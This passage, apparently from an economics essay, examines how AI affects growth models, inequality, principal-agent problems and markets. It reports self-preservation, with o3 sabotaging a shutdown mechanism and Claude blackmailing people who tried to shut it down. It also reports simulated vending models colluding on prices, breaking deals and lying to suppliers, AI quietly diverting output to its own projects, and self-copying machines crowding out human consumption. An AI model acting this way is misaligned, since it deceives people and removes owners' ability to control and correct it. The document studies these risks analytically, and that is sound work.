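Households also decide how much to invest, since they choose c_t and k_{t+1}. If their utility is logarithmic, a common assumption, their best plan is to consume the same fraction, 1 − β, of what they have each year. Consuming 70 out of 290 fits a β of about 0.76. The economy then grows by a factor of β(1 + r), which gives the 10 percent growth. A more patient household, with a β of 0.97, would consume less than 9 units, and the economy would grow by about 41 percent. The pace of growth therefore depends on the patience of people and no one else.

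The formula Y = 0.5K describes everything the machines do. Two hundred units of capital produce 100 units of output, no matter who owns them or how carefully anyone supervises them. If the machines worked properly only under supervision, the formula would need the amount of supervision as a second input.

Property rights are harder to spot because they appear only as a repeated number. The 220 units at the end of this year's budget line are the 220 units at the start of next year's. Nobody takes any of them, and the household pays nothing to protect them. If owners had to take 10 units a year out of investment to pay for guards and courts, growth would fall from 10 to 5 percent.

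The fixed number of decision-makers becomes visible only in models with many households. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, numbers the households along a line from 0 to 1 and adds up their holdings:

$$\int_0^1 k_{i,t}\, di = K_t$$

At 10 percent growth, the capital stock on the right doubles every seven or eight years, but the range of i on the left stays the same. In some models the population grows, but only by adding people. Copying an AI system increases K but does not add another i with its own budget.

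### Two economies with the same GDP

Now suppose that AI systems direct some of the output to projects of their own, which people neither asked for nor benefit from.

| | People control all output | AI directs part of it |
|---|---|---|
| People's consumption | 70 | 40 |
| AI's own projects | 0 | 30 |
| Investment | 30 | 30 |
| Output | 100 | 100 |
| Growth | 10% | 10% |

If statisticians record the AI's 30 units as final spending, the two economies have the same output and growth, so we can't tell from either figure who is in control. An economist who fitted the household model to either economy's accounts would see 70 units of consumption and infer a β of 0.76. People would appear to have chosen this outcome in both economies, although in the second they got only 40 units.

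The gap can also widen without showing up in GDP. Suppose output starts at 100 units and grows 10 percent a year, while people's consumption stays at 70 units and AI takes the rest of the spending that isn't investment. After ten years, output is about 259 units and non-investment spending is about 182, of which people still get 70.

Current accounting rules might not record the AI's projects as final spending, though. In the national accounts, companies don't consume, so their purchases count as either production costs or investment. If the projects counted as costs, GDP would suddenly drop to 70, which would be hard to miss. If they counted as investment, perhaps because the AI was writing software that its company put on the books, GDP would still be 100, but the recorded capital stock would reach 250 instead of 220. Next year's output would be 110 either way, so capital would appear to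 have become less productive. That would be a clue, but a glut of badly planned data centers would have the same effect. Surveys of household spending would settle the question sooner, because they would show people consuming 40.

### An exam question

The economist Bryan Caplan once gave his PhD students a problem, posted on Econlib as *AI and GE*, that depends on the difference between what an economy produces and what people get. In the problem, researchers invent and patent a perfect substitute for human labor with zero marginal cost. Students had to work out what happens to human welfare before and after the patent expires.

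Caplan's own answer, also on Econlib, is that people on average gain in both periods. While the patent lasts, its holder limits the supply to keep the price above zero, so wages fall but not to zero. The AIs produce more and "only humans get to consume", so GDP per human rises. Since wages have fallen, the owners of land, machines and patents must gain more than workers lose. Once the patent expires, wages drop to zero, output soars and these owners get all the output. People who have only their labor to sell starve unless charity or the state supports them.

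The Cobb–Douglas economy with 4 machines and 9 workers illustrates how much depends on the remark about consumption. It produces 60 units, all of which go to people. If the patent-holder rents out 27 AI workers, output doubles to 120 and the wage halves to 1.67. (The number 27 is arbitrary, because with this formula renting out more would always bring in more money.) The machines' owners get 60, human workers 15 and the patent-holder 45, so total human income has doubled.

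If the AI workers kept their wages and spent them, people would get 75 of the 120 units, which is still more than before because the additional labor makes their machines more valuable. But if the AIs saved, and built machines until there were again 4 for every 9 workers, wages and returns would return to their original levels. The economy would then produce 240 units, quadrupling GDP per human, but people would get 60 of them, the same as before AI.

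The economist Garett Jones explicitly states the same assumption, which most authors leave implicit in the budget constraint. In Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), Tyler Cowen quotes his argument that capital and labor will complement each other "as long as the economy is for humans", so that a vast increase in capital would shrink capital's share of income to zero. Cowen calls this a thought experiment, not a prediction.

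### Who inherits the robots?

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) is a much-discussed essay about the owners who do so well in Caplan's answer. Philip Trammell, who wrote the survey with Korinek, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reconsider Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich build more machines and the number of workers stays the same, each machine earns less and wages rise, so the growth in inequality corrects itself. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital is not a good substitute for labor, at least in the United States. But robots that need no workers would remain useful as they multiplied, so this correction would stop.

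Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient to show how unequal incomes could become. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. But poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in houses, which can't be used to build robots, while the coefficient for shares in public companies is about 0.9 or higher. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved and earned at the same rate. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

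In practice, some people would save more and earn higher returns than others. If two equally rich families reinvest everything, one earning 10 percent a year and the other 20, the second is almost 80 times richer after 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect such gaps to last, because the fastest-growing firms are often private and open mainly to large investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would have to be global, since owners could otherwise build their next robots wherever taxes were lowest.

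People make few economic decisions in the world Trammell and Patel describe. AI advisers make the investment decisions, and anyone with the same budget for advice gets equally good advice. New entrepreneurs no longer disturb old fortunes, because the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". In a footnote, Trammell and Patel imagine a variant in which the state owns all the capital and AI entrepreneurs compete with one another. Private individuals then choose what to consume and take part in politics, but they make no decisions about production. Where capital stays private, owners still choose how much to save and how much risk to take. They predict that some owners will restrict even those choices by setting up trusts that stop their heirs from spending the money. Trammell and Patel therefore largely give up the assumption that households direct investment,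 which makes their argument depend even more on the assumptions about income and property.

### Would labor's share really fall to zero?

Several economists objected to the essay's claims about substitution. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but he calls a share of 100 percent a "knife-edge" case, and he reports that Séb Krier reached basically the same conclusion. Labor's share can fall all the way to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, or if capital keeps growing forever relative to labor. Capital will keep growing only if

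$$A > \delta + \rho$$

where A is what one more unit of capital produces when capital is already extremely abundant, δ is depreciation, and ρ is the return people require for postponing consumption. Albrecht puts ρ at about 3 percent. He thinks δ could be 30 percent for advanced AI hardware, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete, and the hurdle is then 33 percent. The small economy above clears it, since Y = 0.5K means that another unit of capital always adds half a unit of output, however much there is already. Albrecht doubts that returns would hold up like this forever. If land became scarce, for example, accumulation could stop with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

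Trammell and Patel concede part of this. They expect the share of income going to natural resources, now small, to reach 100 percent if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, though this may not happen for a long time. Landowners would then collect the income that had gone to robot owners, which would not help workers.

Another possibility is that people will always want some things from other people, such as live concerts. Trammell's follow-up essay starts from a case in which this saves labor's share. A person gets utility from machine-made goods K and human labor L according to

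$$u = 10\,(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human labor only 1, but people tire of machine-made goods as these become plentiful. One unit of labor gets 9 percent of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52 percent when there are five, and 99 percent when there are ten. Trammell still expects labor's share to approach zero in the long run. One of his reasons is that a concert takes up an evening the audience could spend on machine-made entertainment that is better in every way except that no human performs it.

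Albrecht and Trammell disagree about how much workers will get compared with owners, but in both models the workers and owners are all people. In Albrecht's, accumulation stops when people would rather consume, so the limit depends on human impatience. AI managers instructed to grow would not become impatient, and they might keep building until the return only just covered depreciation. That would lower the required return on chips only slightly, from 33 percent to 30, but for machines that wear out at 5 percent a year it would fall from 8 percent to 5. Patel later discussed with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas what happens if some people, or AIs, value accumulating wealth for its own sake.

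### The premises the essay leaves out

Other critics accepted the economics but disputed the assumptions behind it. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) separates the essay's stated premises from its unstated ones. The essay states that machines will fully replace labor and that governments will not redistribute much. It also assumes, without saying so, that humanity survives, that people remain the main holders of capital, that they can still make sensible investment decisions when machines are far more intelligent, and that everyone goes on respecting property rights even when one person owns a galaxy. Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from all these premises as a matter of basic math, but he sees little reason to grant them. He also finds it funny that the essay considers charitable trusts as a growing class of owners, but not AIs. His post includes a reaction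 from Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI would acquire such fantastic abilities and still be under human control and subject to property law as people understood it in 2025.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay. He expects AIs to end up owning the capital and people's share of it to fall to roughly zero, even if nobody steals anything. When technology changes quickly, new kinds of capital keep appearing, and an investor who cannot tell which ones matter cannot just buy a slice of everything. AIs would be better informed than people and would invest better. Kulveit also doubts the essay's hopes for democracy. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some political power even without economic power, because many of them could cause great destruction, for instance with engineered viruses. Kulveit replies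 that viruses mostly endanger people and are less of a threat to a state that runs on machines.

If these critics are right, the proposed remedies may also fail. In a later note, Trammell and Patel say that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would cause no inefficiency in an economy like Y = 0.5K. But Mowshowitz points out that AIs do not consume in the usual sense, so such a tax would fall only on people. In the example of two economies with identical GDPs, a 10 percent consumption tax raises 7 units in the first economy but only 4 in the second if the AI's projects count as investment.

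One defense of the essay is that a short disclaimer would cover most of the objections, since no author can examine every premise. Trammell and Patel write that they only want to explore what follows if Piketty's model of inequality comes true through AI. They could have added that they assume AI systems do what people want and that today's laws and markets survive.

Critics answer that AIs could do "what people want" without any person receiving the income. They imagine a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AIs in charge because he trusts them more than human trustees, and tells them to reinvest whatever the foundation earns. The AIs do as he asked and nobody breaks the law, but none of the income reaches a person. The example is relevant to the essay because Trammell and Patel themselves expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and trusts that commit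 to spending slowly. The disclaimer would therefore also have to include the assumption that income ends up with people who can spend it. With that addition, it seems a fair way to present a conditional argument. It would do less to support the essay as a forecast, and parts of the essay read like one, such as the claim that "approximately everything will eventually belong" to the heirs of today's richest people.

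### Saving up for AI workers

Trammell and Patel work out what today's distribution of wealth would lead to after full automation. Maresca asks how people would behave now if they expected their wealth to determine how many AI workers they get. In the model, AI one day replaces all human workers, and annual productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent. Nobody knows the date in advance. The total amount of labor stays the same, but from then on household i controls

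$$l_i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\int_0^1 (k_j/K)^{\lambda}\, dj}$$

units of it and collects the wages. The ratio k_i/K is the household's capital compared with the average on the day AI arrives, and λ determines how much wealth matters. Maresca leaves open whether the rich get more AI labor through markets or through politics.

If λ is zero, everyone gets the same amount. If it is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more, and very high values come close to winner-take-all. The second column of the table below is a separate illustration with two households, one three times as rich as the other. The interest rates are from Maresca's simulations, in which all households start equal. The simulations use two forecasts of when such AI will arrive, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus.

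| λ | Richer household's share of AI labor | One-year interest rate (Cotra) | One-year interest rate (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 75% | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 90% | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 99% | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Interest rates rise because capital now has a second use. A household that is deciding whether to save one more unit weighs

$$u'(c_t) = \beta\, E\big[(1+r_{t+1})\,u'(c_{t+1})\big] + p\,\lambda\,\frac{W}{k_{t+1}}$$

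The left side is the satisfaction the household gives up by consuming one unit less today. The first term on the right is the ordinary reward for saving, which also appears in the models without AI. The second is the probability p that AI arrives next year, multiplied by the value of the extra wages that a little more wealth would then bring in. W is the value the household places on all its future AI wages, discounted for the wait, and one more unit of capital raises those wages by a fraction λ/k. Holding capital gives a household a claim on future AI workers, but lending money does not, so lenders demand a much higher interest rate.

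The simulated households start out equal and save equally, so none gains a larger share of AI labor. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each household does what is best for itself and all end up with less to consume. The savings rate starts at about 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The interest rates come from the same simulations, so their size is equally doubtful. Maresca also notes that the average household probably expects economic conditions to stay much as they are. The direction of the effect is more believable, because it requires only that some people expect wealth to buy control of AI and act on that expectation.

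Households as a group always receive all of the AI labor, however unequal the competition between them, because the integral in the formula for l_i runs over households only. If an AI system held capital of its own, it would belong in that integral too. With λ at 1, and an AI holding 1 unit of capital alongside two households with 3 units and 1 unit, the households would get 80 percent of the AI labor. In Maresca's model, too, every AI worker earns the full wage for its household year after year, and the household never has to check what its workers are doing.

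## What changes when AI acts for its owner but imperfectly?

In practice, owners have to check what their AI does. A company that puts an AI agent in charge of customer service owns the agent and keeps the revenue, but it can't read every conversation or write a rule for every complaint. Economists have studied this principal–agent problem for decades, mostly with employees and company managers in mind, and much of what they learned applies to AI. Their usual remedy, tying pay to performance, applies less well because it relies on an agent that wants money.

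### The price of not being able to watch

In a standard example, an owner hires an agent to run a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 0.5 if the agent takes it easy and 0.9 if the agent makes an effort. The agent would need to be paid 10 to make up for the tiredness and lost leisure, but the effort is worthwhile because it adds 40 to the project's expected value. If the owner could see the effort, she would pay 10 for it and keep 80 on average. Often she can't see it, a problem economists call hidden action, so a lazy agent can blame a failed project on bad luck.

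The owner can pay for results instead. If she offers a bonus B for success, the agent makes the effort only if

$$0.9B - 10 \ge 0.5B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \ge 25$$

With a bonus of 25, the agent receives 22.5 on average and has 12.5 left after the cost of the effort. The owner keeps 67.5. She can recover the agent's 12.5 by charging it in advance. The job is then just worth taking, and she ends up with 80, the same as if she had been able to watch the agent work. Franchise fees work a little like this.

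An agent without savings can't pay a deposit, so worthwhile effort may not happen. Suppose effort raises the chance of success only to 0.7. It still adds 20 at a cost of 10, but it would take a bonus of 50 to motivate the agent, which would leave the owner with 35 on average. She gets 50 from an agent who doesn't make the effort, so she offers no bonus. If the agent could pay a deposit of 25, she would offer the bonus and be left with 60.

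All of this assumes an agent that wants money, dislikes effort and has something to lose. A company's AI agent has no savings, and any bonus would go into the company's own account. Immorlica and colleagues therefore assume that payments cannot motivate AI agents.

The owner might not need to pay an AI agent a bonus. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, while developers can, at least in principle, give an AI agent an objective that leaves it no reason to shirk. The owner in the example would then keep the full 90, minus the cost of computing. But Hadfield and Koh also warn that advanced AI systems are opaque and might cheat in ways people cannot detect. The owner would therefore still have to know what the agent is trying to do, even without paying a bonus.

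### Writing the goal instead of paying for it

The classic theory takes the goals of both parties as given and studies which rewards will align them. Korinek and Balwit (2022) argue in *Aligned with Whom?* that with AI, the more basic problem is giving the agent the right goal in the first place. This can go wrong in three ways. The owner may not know what she wants. In one of their examples, a developer tells a recommendation system to maximize engagement and is dismayed that it also increases political polarization. The owner may also fail to convey what she wants. In another example, a man who wants to call his brother tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon" and wakes his boss, because his brother is in the contact list as "Jonathan". Or the AI system may take the wrong actions in pursuit of a sound goal.

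The phone example is dated because today's language models have much more of the common sense it requires. Better AI helps less with the first problem, because an owner who has forgotten that she cares about polarization won't mention it even to a more capable assistant.

In Korinek and Balwit's account of the classic principal-agent problem, the principal can't reprogram the agent's dislike of hard work and uses incentives instead. They add that the contrast between paying an agent and designing one isn't sharp, since parents and military leaders try to instill goals in people, and programmers often have to work around systems they can't rewrite.

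Hadfield and Koh compare an AI system's training objective to an incomplete contract. No employment contract covers every situation, but courts and shared customs fill the gaps, so an employer doesn't need a clause against stealing from the neighbors. In an AI system, whatever training happened to produce fills the gaps, sometimes with surprising results. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

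Even without such surprises, an objective usually rewards what the owner can measure. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI sales agent divides 10 hours of computing time between closing sales and giving customers accurate information, and that each activity is worth 20 times the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split yields about 45 from each, or 89 in total. If the company measures only sales and trains the agent on them, the agent will spend all 10 hours selling. Its score rises from 45 to 63, while its total value to the company falls from 89 to 63.

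The textbook response with human employees is to weaken the incentive. Someone on a fixed salary has no financial reason to neglect the part of the job that nobody measures, and may do that part out of habit or conscience. Whether this works for AI depends on the habits it acquired in training. The owner could also correct the AI's goal once she notices the problem, but Hadfield and Koh question whether AI agents will always let her. They cite safety tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

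If imperfect agents only wasted output, economists could keep treating AI as capital and lower its assumed productivity. In the small economy where Y = 0.5K, suppose that the machines' mistakes destroy a tenth of output. Each unit of capital then yields 0.45, the return falls from 45 to 40 percent, and growth falls from 10 to about 6 percent. If 4 units of supervision a year prevented all the waste, growth would be about 8.5 percent, so owners would pay for it. Households would still own the machines and collect everything they produced. Treating AI as capital works less well when mistakes change how people behave or what things cost.

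### Accurate advice that is worth nothing

Immorlica and colleagues show that an AI agent that only gives advice, and never says anything false, can still be useless. In one of their examples, a shopper chooses between two products. Product A is certain to be worth 0 to her. Product B has two features she can't see, each with a 50% chance of being present, and is worth 2 to her if it has both and −1 otherwise. B is worth −0.25 on average, so without advice she buys A.

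She can ask an AI agent that knows both features but can mention only one. Its developers trained it to be helpful, which they measure by how much its answer improves her prospects when she reads it. Mentioning a feature that B lacks scores 0, because she would have bought A anyway. Mentioning a feature that B has scores 0.5, because B also has the other feature half the time. The agent therefore mentions a good feature whenever it can, which is three times in four.

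A shopper who understands this learns only that B has at least one of the features. In that case B is worth

$$\frac{2 - 1 - 1}{3} = 0$$

on average, and the advice has gained her nothing. An agent that always reported on the first feature, present or not, would be worth 0.25 to her. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that developers could ask users how satisfied they are later, after they have acted on the advice. Their AI agent has no other reason to care, whereas a human consultant might want a client's project to succeed because it would look good on a résumé.

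Users may also adapt in ways that backfire. In a second example, an AI agent that writes emails tones down humor unless the user strongly requests it, so someone who slightly prefers a funny email learns to exaggerate. But if the agent could have written an email that was both thoroughly professional and fairly funny, the exaggerated request may not produce it, and the user may never learn that it was possible.

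A third example involves no misalignment. A professor writes recommendation letters for strong and typical students, and a strong letter takes effort that costs her 4. She gains 6 if an employer hires a typical student and 10 if it hires a strong one. To keep her from gaining by praising typical students, employers hire only two thirds of the students with strong letters, so that her expected gain from praising a typical student, 6 × 2/3 = 4, equals the cost of the letter. If an AI agent cuts that cost to 1, they hire only one sixth. The professor's average gain per student falls from 1.33 to 0.33, because she can't prove that she wrote the letter herself. Since the AI does exactly what she wants, a model that treats it as a tool captures the loss as well as one that treats it as an agent.

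In each case, a person still makes the final decision. Immorlica and colleagues expect that as people delegate more to AI agents, it may become more natural to give the agents more power in such models. Their example is an agent that rejects job applicants without anyone reviewing the decision.

### When AI does the shopping

Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that buy things for people. These agents would compare prices tirelessly, which should make markets work better, but they would also misjudge what their users want. Users would then get the wrong goods, as if they had made the mistakes themselves. The mistakes also affect everyone, because producers use prices to learn what people want, and the mistakes can stop prices from reflecting those wants.

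Imagine a town of 100 households that each have 10 to spend and like to spend half on tea and half on coffee. Growers supply 100 tins of each, so a tin of either costs 5. Now AI agents take over the shopping. If some spend too much on tea and others too much on coffee, the errors cancel out in the total and prices stay at 5, although individual households get a slightly wrong mix.

Suppose instead that every agent has the same bias and spends 70 percent on tea. The price of tea rises to 7 and the price of coffee falls to 3. At first nobody loses anything, since there are still 100 tins of each and every household gets one of both. But because tea sells for more than twice as much as coffee, growers replant until the prices are equal again, with 140 tins of tea and 60 of coffee. Every household now has too much tea and too little coffee, and this can't be detected from the prices, which are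 both 5.

According to Hadfield and Koh, AI mistakes don't distort prices if two conditions hold. Each buyer must be too small to move prices, and the mistakes must average zero and be independent of one another. The second condition looks doubtful for AI because firms can run copies of one model for many customers, and the copies will tend to make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh raise the same concern about firms that use copies of an agent internally, and they note that automated trading probably worsened the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Third parties could also manipulate the agents, or the agents could favor certain marketplaces.

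The distortions don't always hurt buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Yifan Dai and Andrew Koh in which AI agents' mistaken purchases lower market prices, and consumers can be better off overall despite their losses from the mistakes. They also cite work by Annie Liang on AI "clones" that search for a partner on someone's behalf. A clone can search an unlimited population but represents its owner with small errors. When many traits matter, these errors make the clone's best match worse than the better of two people met in person.

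Bargaining creates another difficulty. Negotiators have long known that it can pay to send someone who is less desperate for a deal. An owner can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than an employee's, so both sides may send agents that refuse to compromise, and then there is no deal. Hadfield and Koh call this a possible race to the bottom. Here each agent follows its owner's instructions perfectly, and both owners would have done better with softer ones. (The economists Ely and Szentes have modeled a more drastic failure, in which prices let AI that makes copies of itself crowd out human consumption.)

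### Failing the owner or harming everyone else

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organization that runs it. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. A shopping agent that buys too much tea fails the person it works for, so it falls short of direct alignment. An agent that refuses every compromise may serve its owner but hurt the other side, so it may have direct alignment without social alignment.

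The recommendation system can fail at either direct or social alignment. If its developer wanted engagement without polarization, the failure is one of direct alignment. If he learns about the polarization and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social. Korinek has classified biased résumé screening both ways. In the 2022 paper, a developer leaves race out of the data to avoid bias, but the system infers it from names and addresses, which counts as a failure of direct alignment. In his 2026 slides, the operator wants only efficiency, so Korinek counts biased screening as a success for the operator and a failure for society. Both readings make sense because the operators' goals differ, so classifying a harmful AI system requires knowing what its operator intended.

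The remedy also depends on who bears the loss. An owner who loses money when his AI fails has a strong reason to fix it. He has no such reason when other people bear the cost, and better control of the AI may then make matters worse. In the earlier example of a project worth 100, suppose that each success also costs outsiders 90, perhaps because the agent wins by deceiving them. Suppose also that the effort cost of 10 is now the price of extra computing time. Raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 then gains the owner 30 after that cost, but it costs outsiders another 36.

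Korinek and Balwit say that one could in principle build society's welfare into the AI system's goal. But people disagree about what is good for society, and economists have known since Kenneth Arrow's work around 1950 that no voting rule short of dictatorship turns individual preferences into a complete and consistent ranking for the group. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ranking, which covers only points on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is good and that discrimination against minorities is bad. An AI system is socially aligned if it never goes against these agreements.

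A socially aligned AI system may still harm some people. Korinek and Balwit note that a company's AI can take customers from a rival without violating any norm, because society accepts competition. They also count workers' wage losses from automation among the effects on others that society should weigh. In that sense, growth models in which wages collapse already contain a possible failure of social alignment, even though every machine in them obeys its owner.

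### AI agents in charge of a shop

Anthropic explored some of these problems in its San Francisco lunchroom in 2025. With Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems, it put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop. The programmer Simon Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told Claude that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. These instructions imitated a human shopkeeper's incentives only in words, because the agent owned nothing and could not really go bankrupt.

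In the first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, an AI agent running a shop lost money. The company's staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes and other things far below cost. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, a web browser, better records that always showed what the agent had paid for its stock, and additional shops in New York and London. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. The agent still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so that a person had to check each purchase.

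Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a boss, a second AI agent that set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the boss approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of the boss. It attributes the boss's failure to help to the two agents running on the same model and sharing the same blind spots.

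Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong of who should go last when decision-makers check the same work in turn. Each one's score is the chance of correcting an existing mistake divided by the chance of introducing a new one, and the one with the highest score should go last. Suppose that an AI agent corrects 60 percent of mistakes and introduces one in 6 percent of the cases that were right, while a person corrects 40 percent and introduces one in 2 percent. The AI scores 10 and the person 20, so the person should go last. If half the cases start out wrong, that order leaves 15.3 percent wrong, against 16.5 percent in the opposite order. If the AI introduced mistakes in only 1 percent of right cases, its score would be 60 and it should go last. This calculation assumes that the two make mistakes independently, which was not true of the shopkeeper and its boss.

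Anthropic found that procedures helped more than the boss did. The shopkeeping agent had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic. The agents still made mistakes. They were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

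Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because training the models to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the shopkeeper had a goal that was not in its instructions, and it often followed that goal instead. But the losses went to customers, who received everything the shop gave away.

The improvement is harder to interpret because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during overlapping periods, and its staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. A less friendly test in a newspaper's offices suggests that the gains were fragile. According to Futurism, AI agents there started with $1,000 and ran out of money after ordering, among other things, a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

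Simulations allow cleaner comparisons between models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

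In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models compete in a vending simulation set on a busy street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email one another under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

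Judged by its account balance, Claude Opus 5 served its operator better than its rivals did. Price-fixing hurts customers, but breaking a price-fixing agreement helps them, so some of the broken promises may have benefited the public, though the lies to suppliers did not. A real company would also worry about lawsuits and its reputation, which the score leaves out. An operator who cared about those things might regard Claude Opus 5's behavior as a failure of direct alignment too.

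Other tests put AI agents on both sides of a trade. In a one-week test in December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend on one another's belongings, according to NDTV. Claude interviewed the employees, then AI agents listed the items, haggled and closed the deals without human intervention. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, one of the company's questions was whether stronger models would have an advantage. Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments from 2025 that suggest they might, because some AI agents could get much better deals than others. If this holds in real markets, people who can afford better agents will pay less for the same goods.

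### Who pays when an agent goes too far?

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents went well beyond their assignments. These cases raise the question of the deposit again, since an agent with nothing to lose can't compensate anyone. The simplest answer is that the owner should pay. Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule requiring any AI agent that signs contracts to be registered to an identified person or company, who is legally responsible for everything it does. In the example where each success costs outsiders 90, an owner who had to compensate them would gain only 4 from the extra computing time, which costs 10, so she would not buy it.

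Existing law doesn't make owners liable for everything their AI agents do. Courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an employer is usually liable only for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. It's hard to say what lies outside an AI agent's authority if its only instruction was to make $1 million. Liability for everything would solve that problem, but it might discourage people from using agents that do more good than harm. Hadfield and Koh consider an alternative in which AI agents hold assets that a court could seize. Those assets would give the agents the savings that the deposit requires.

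A record of past behavior could replace some of the deposit, because an agent that breaks its promises would lose future business. Hadfield and Koh ask whether a single, perhaps accidental, violation should exclude an agent forever, and they warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. Records also require a stable identity, which AI agents don't yet have. Without one, a firm could retire an agent with a bad record and start an identical copy under another name.

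## Can market prices keep self-copying AI working for people?

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which the software, rather than a firm, determines how many copies of itself get made. Firms own all the machines, can switch any of them off, and trade them in competitive markets. If buyers know exactly what each machine does, prices can keep the software working for people. If buyers are even slightly unsure, the only lasting outcome is one in which machines make only more machines.

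### Machines that build machines

The economy has two inputs, hardware (H) and electricity (E). Output can take the form of consumer goods or new hardware, one unit for one unit, and hardware wears out after a single period. If the economy replaces what wears out, people can consume

$$C = F(H,E) - H$$

Natural resources limit the supply of electricity, which Ely and Szentes set at 1. As an illustration, take F = 4HE/(H + E):

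| Hardware | Output | Needed for replacement | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one unit of hardware. Beyond that, another machine adds less to output than it costs to replace, and at three units the hardware uses up everything it makes. (Ely and Szentes assume what economists call the Inada conditions, under which the first sliver of hardware would be infinitely productive. Here a sliver yields only four times what it costs. This breaks the assumption but does no harm to the example.)

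Ely and Szentes begin with an economy in which people run the firms. Each firm uses one unit of hardware and chooses how much electricity to buy and how to split its output. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every firm makes as much profit as it can and buyers want exactly what sellers offer. In the example, hardware, electricity and consumer goods all cost 1 per unit. A firm buys one unit each of hardware and electricity, makes two units of output, sells one as hardware and one as consumer goods, and breaks even. People own the electricity, so they earn 1 unit and spend it on the consumer goods. This outcome is the best in the table, consistent with the first welfare theorem, which says that competitive markets waste nothing.

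In the second economy, a machine's software determines how it divides its work between copying itself and making consumer goods. A machine of type h makes h copies before it makes any consumer goods. The best type for people has h = 1, because it replaces itself and then makes only goods for people. Firms still decide how much electricity each machine gets. Ely and Szentes consider this a best case for people because machines can be unplugged. But nobody can rewrite the software, and each new machine runs the same software as the machine that built it.

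Occasionally a copying error produces a variant, such as one with h = 1.1. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if no variant that starts out rare can outgrow the ordinary machines. Biologists apply much the same test to a mutant gene in a population. Each ordinary machine leaves exactly one successor, so a variant spreads if it leaves more than one, whether or not it has goals.

### When buyers know the software

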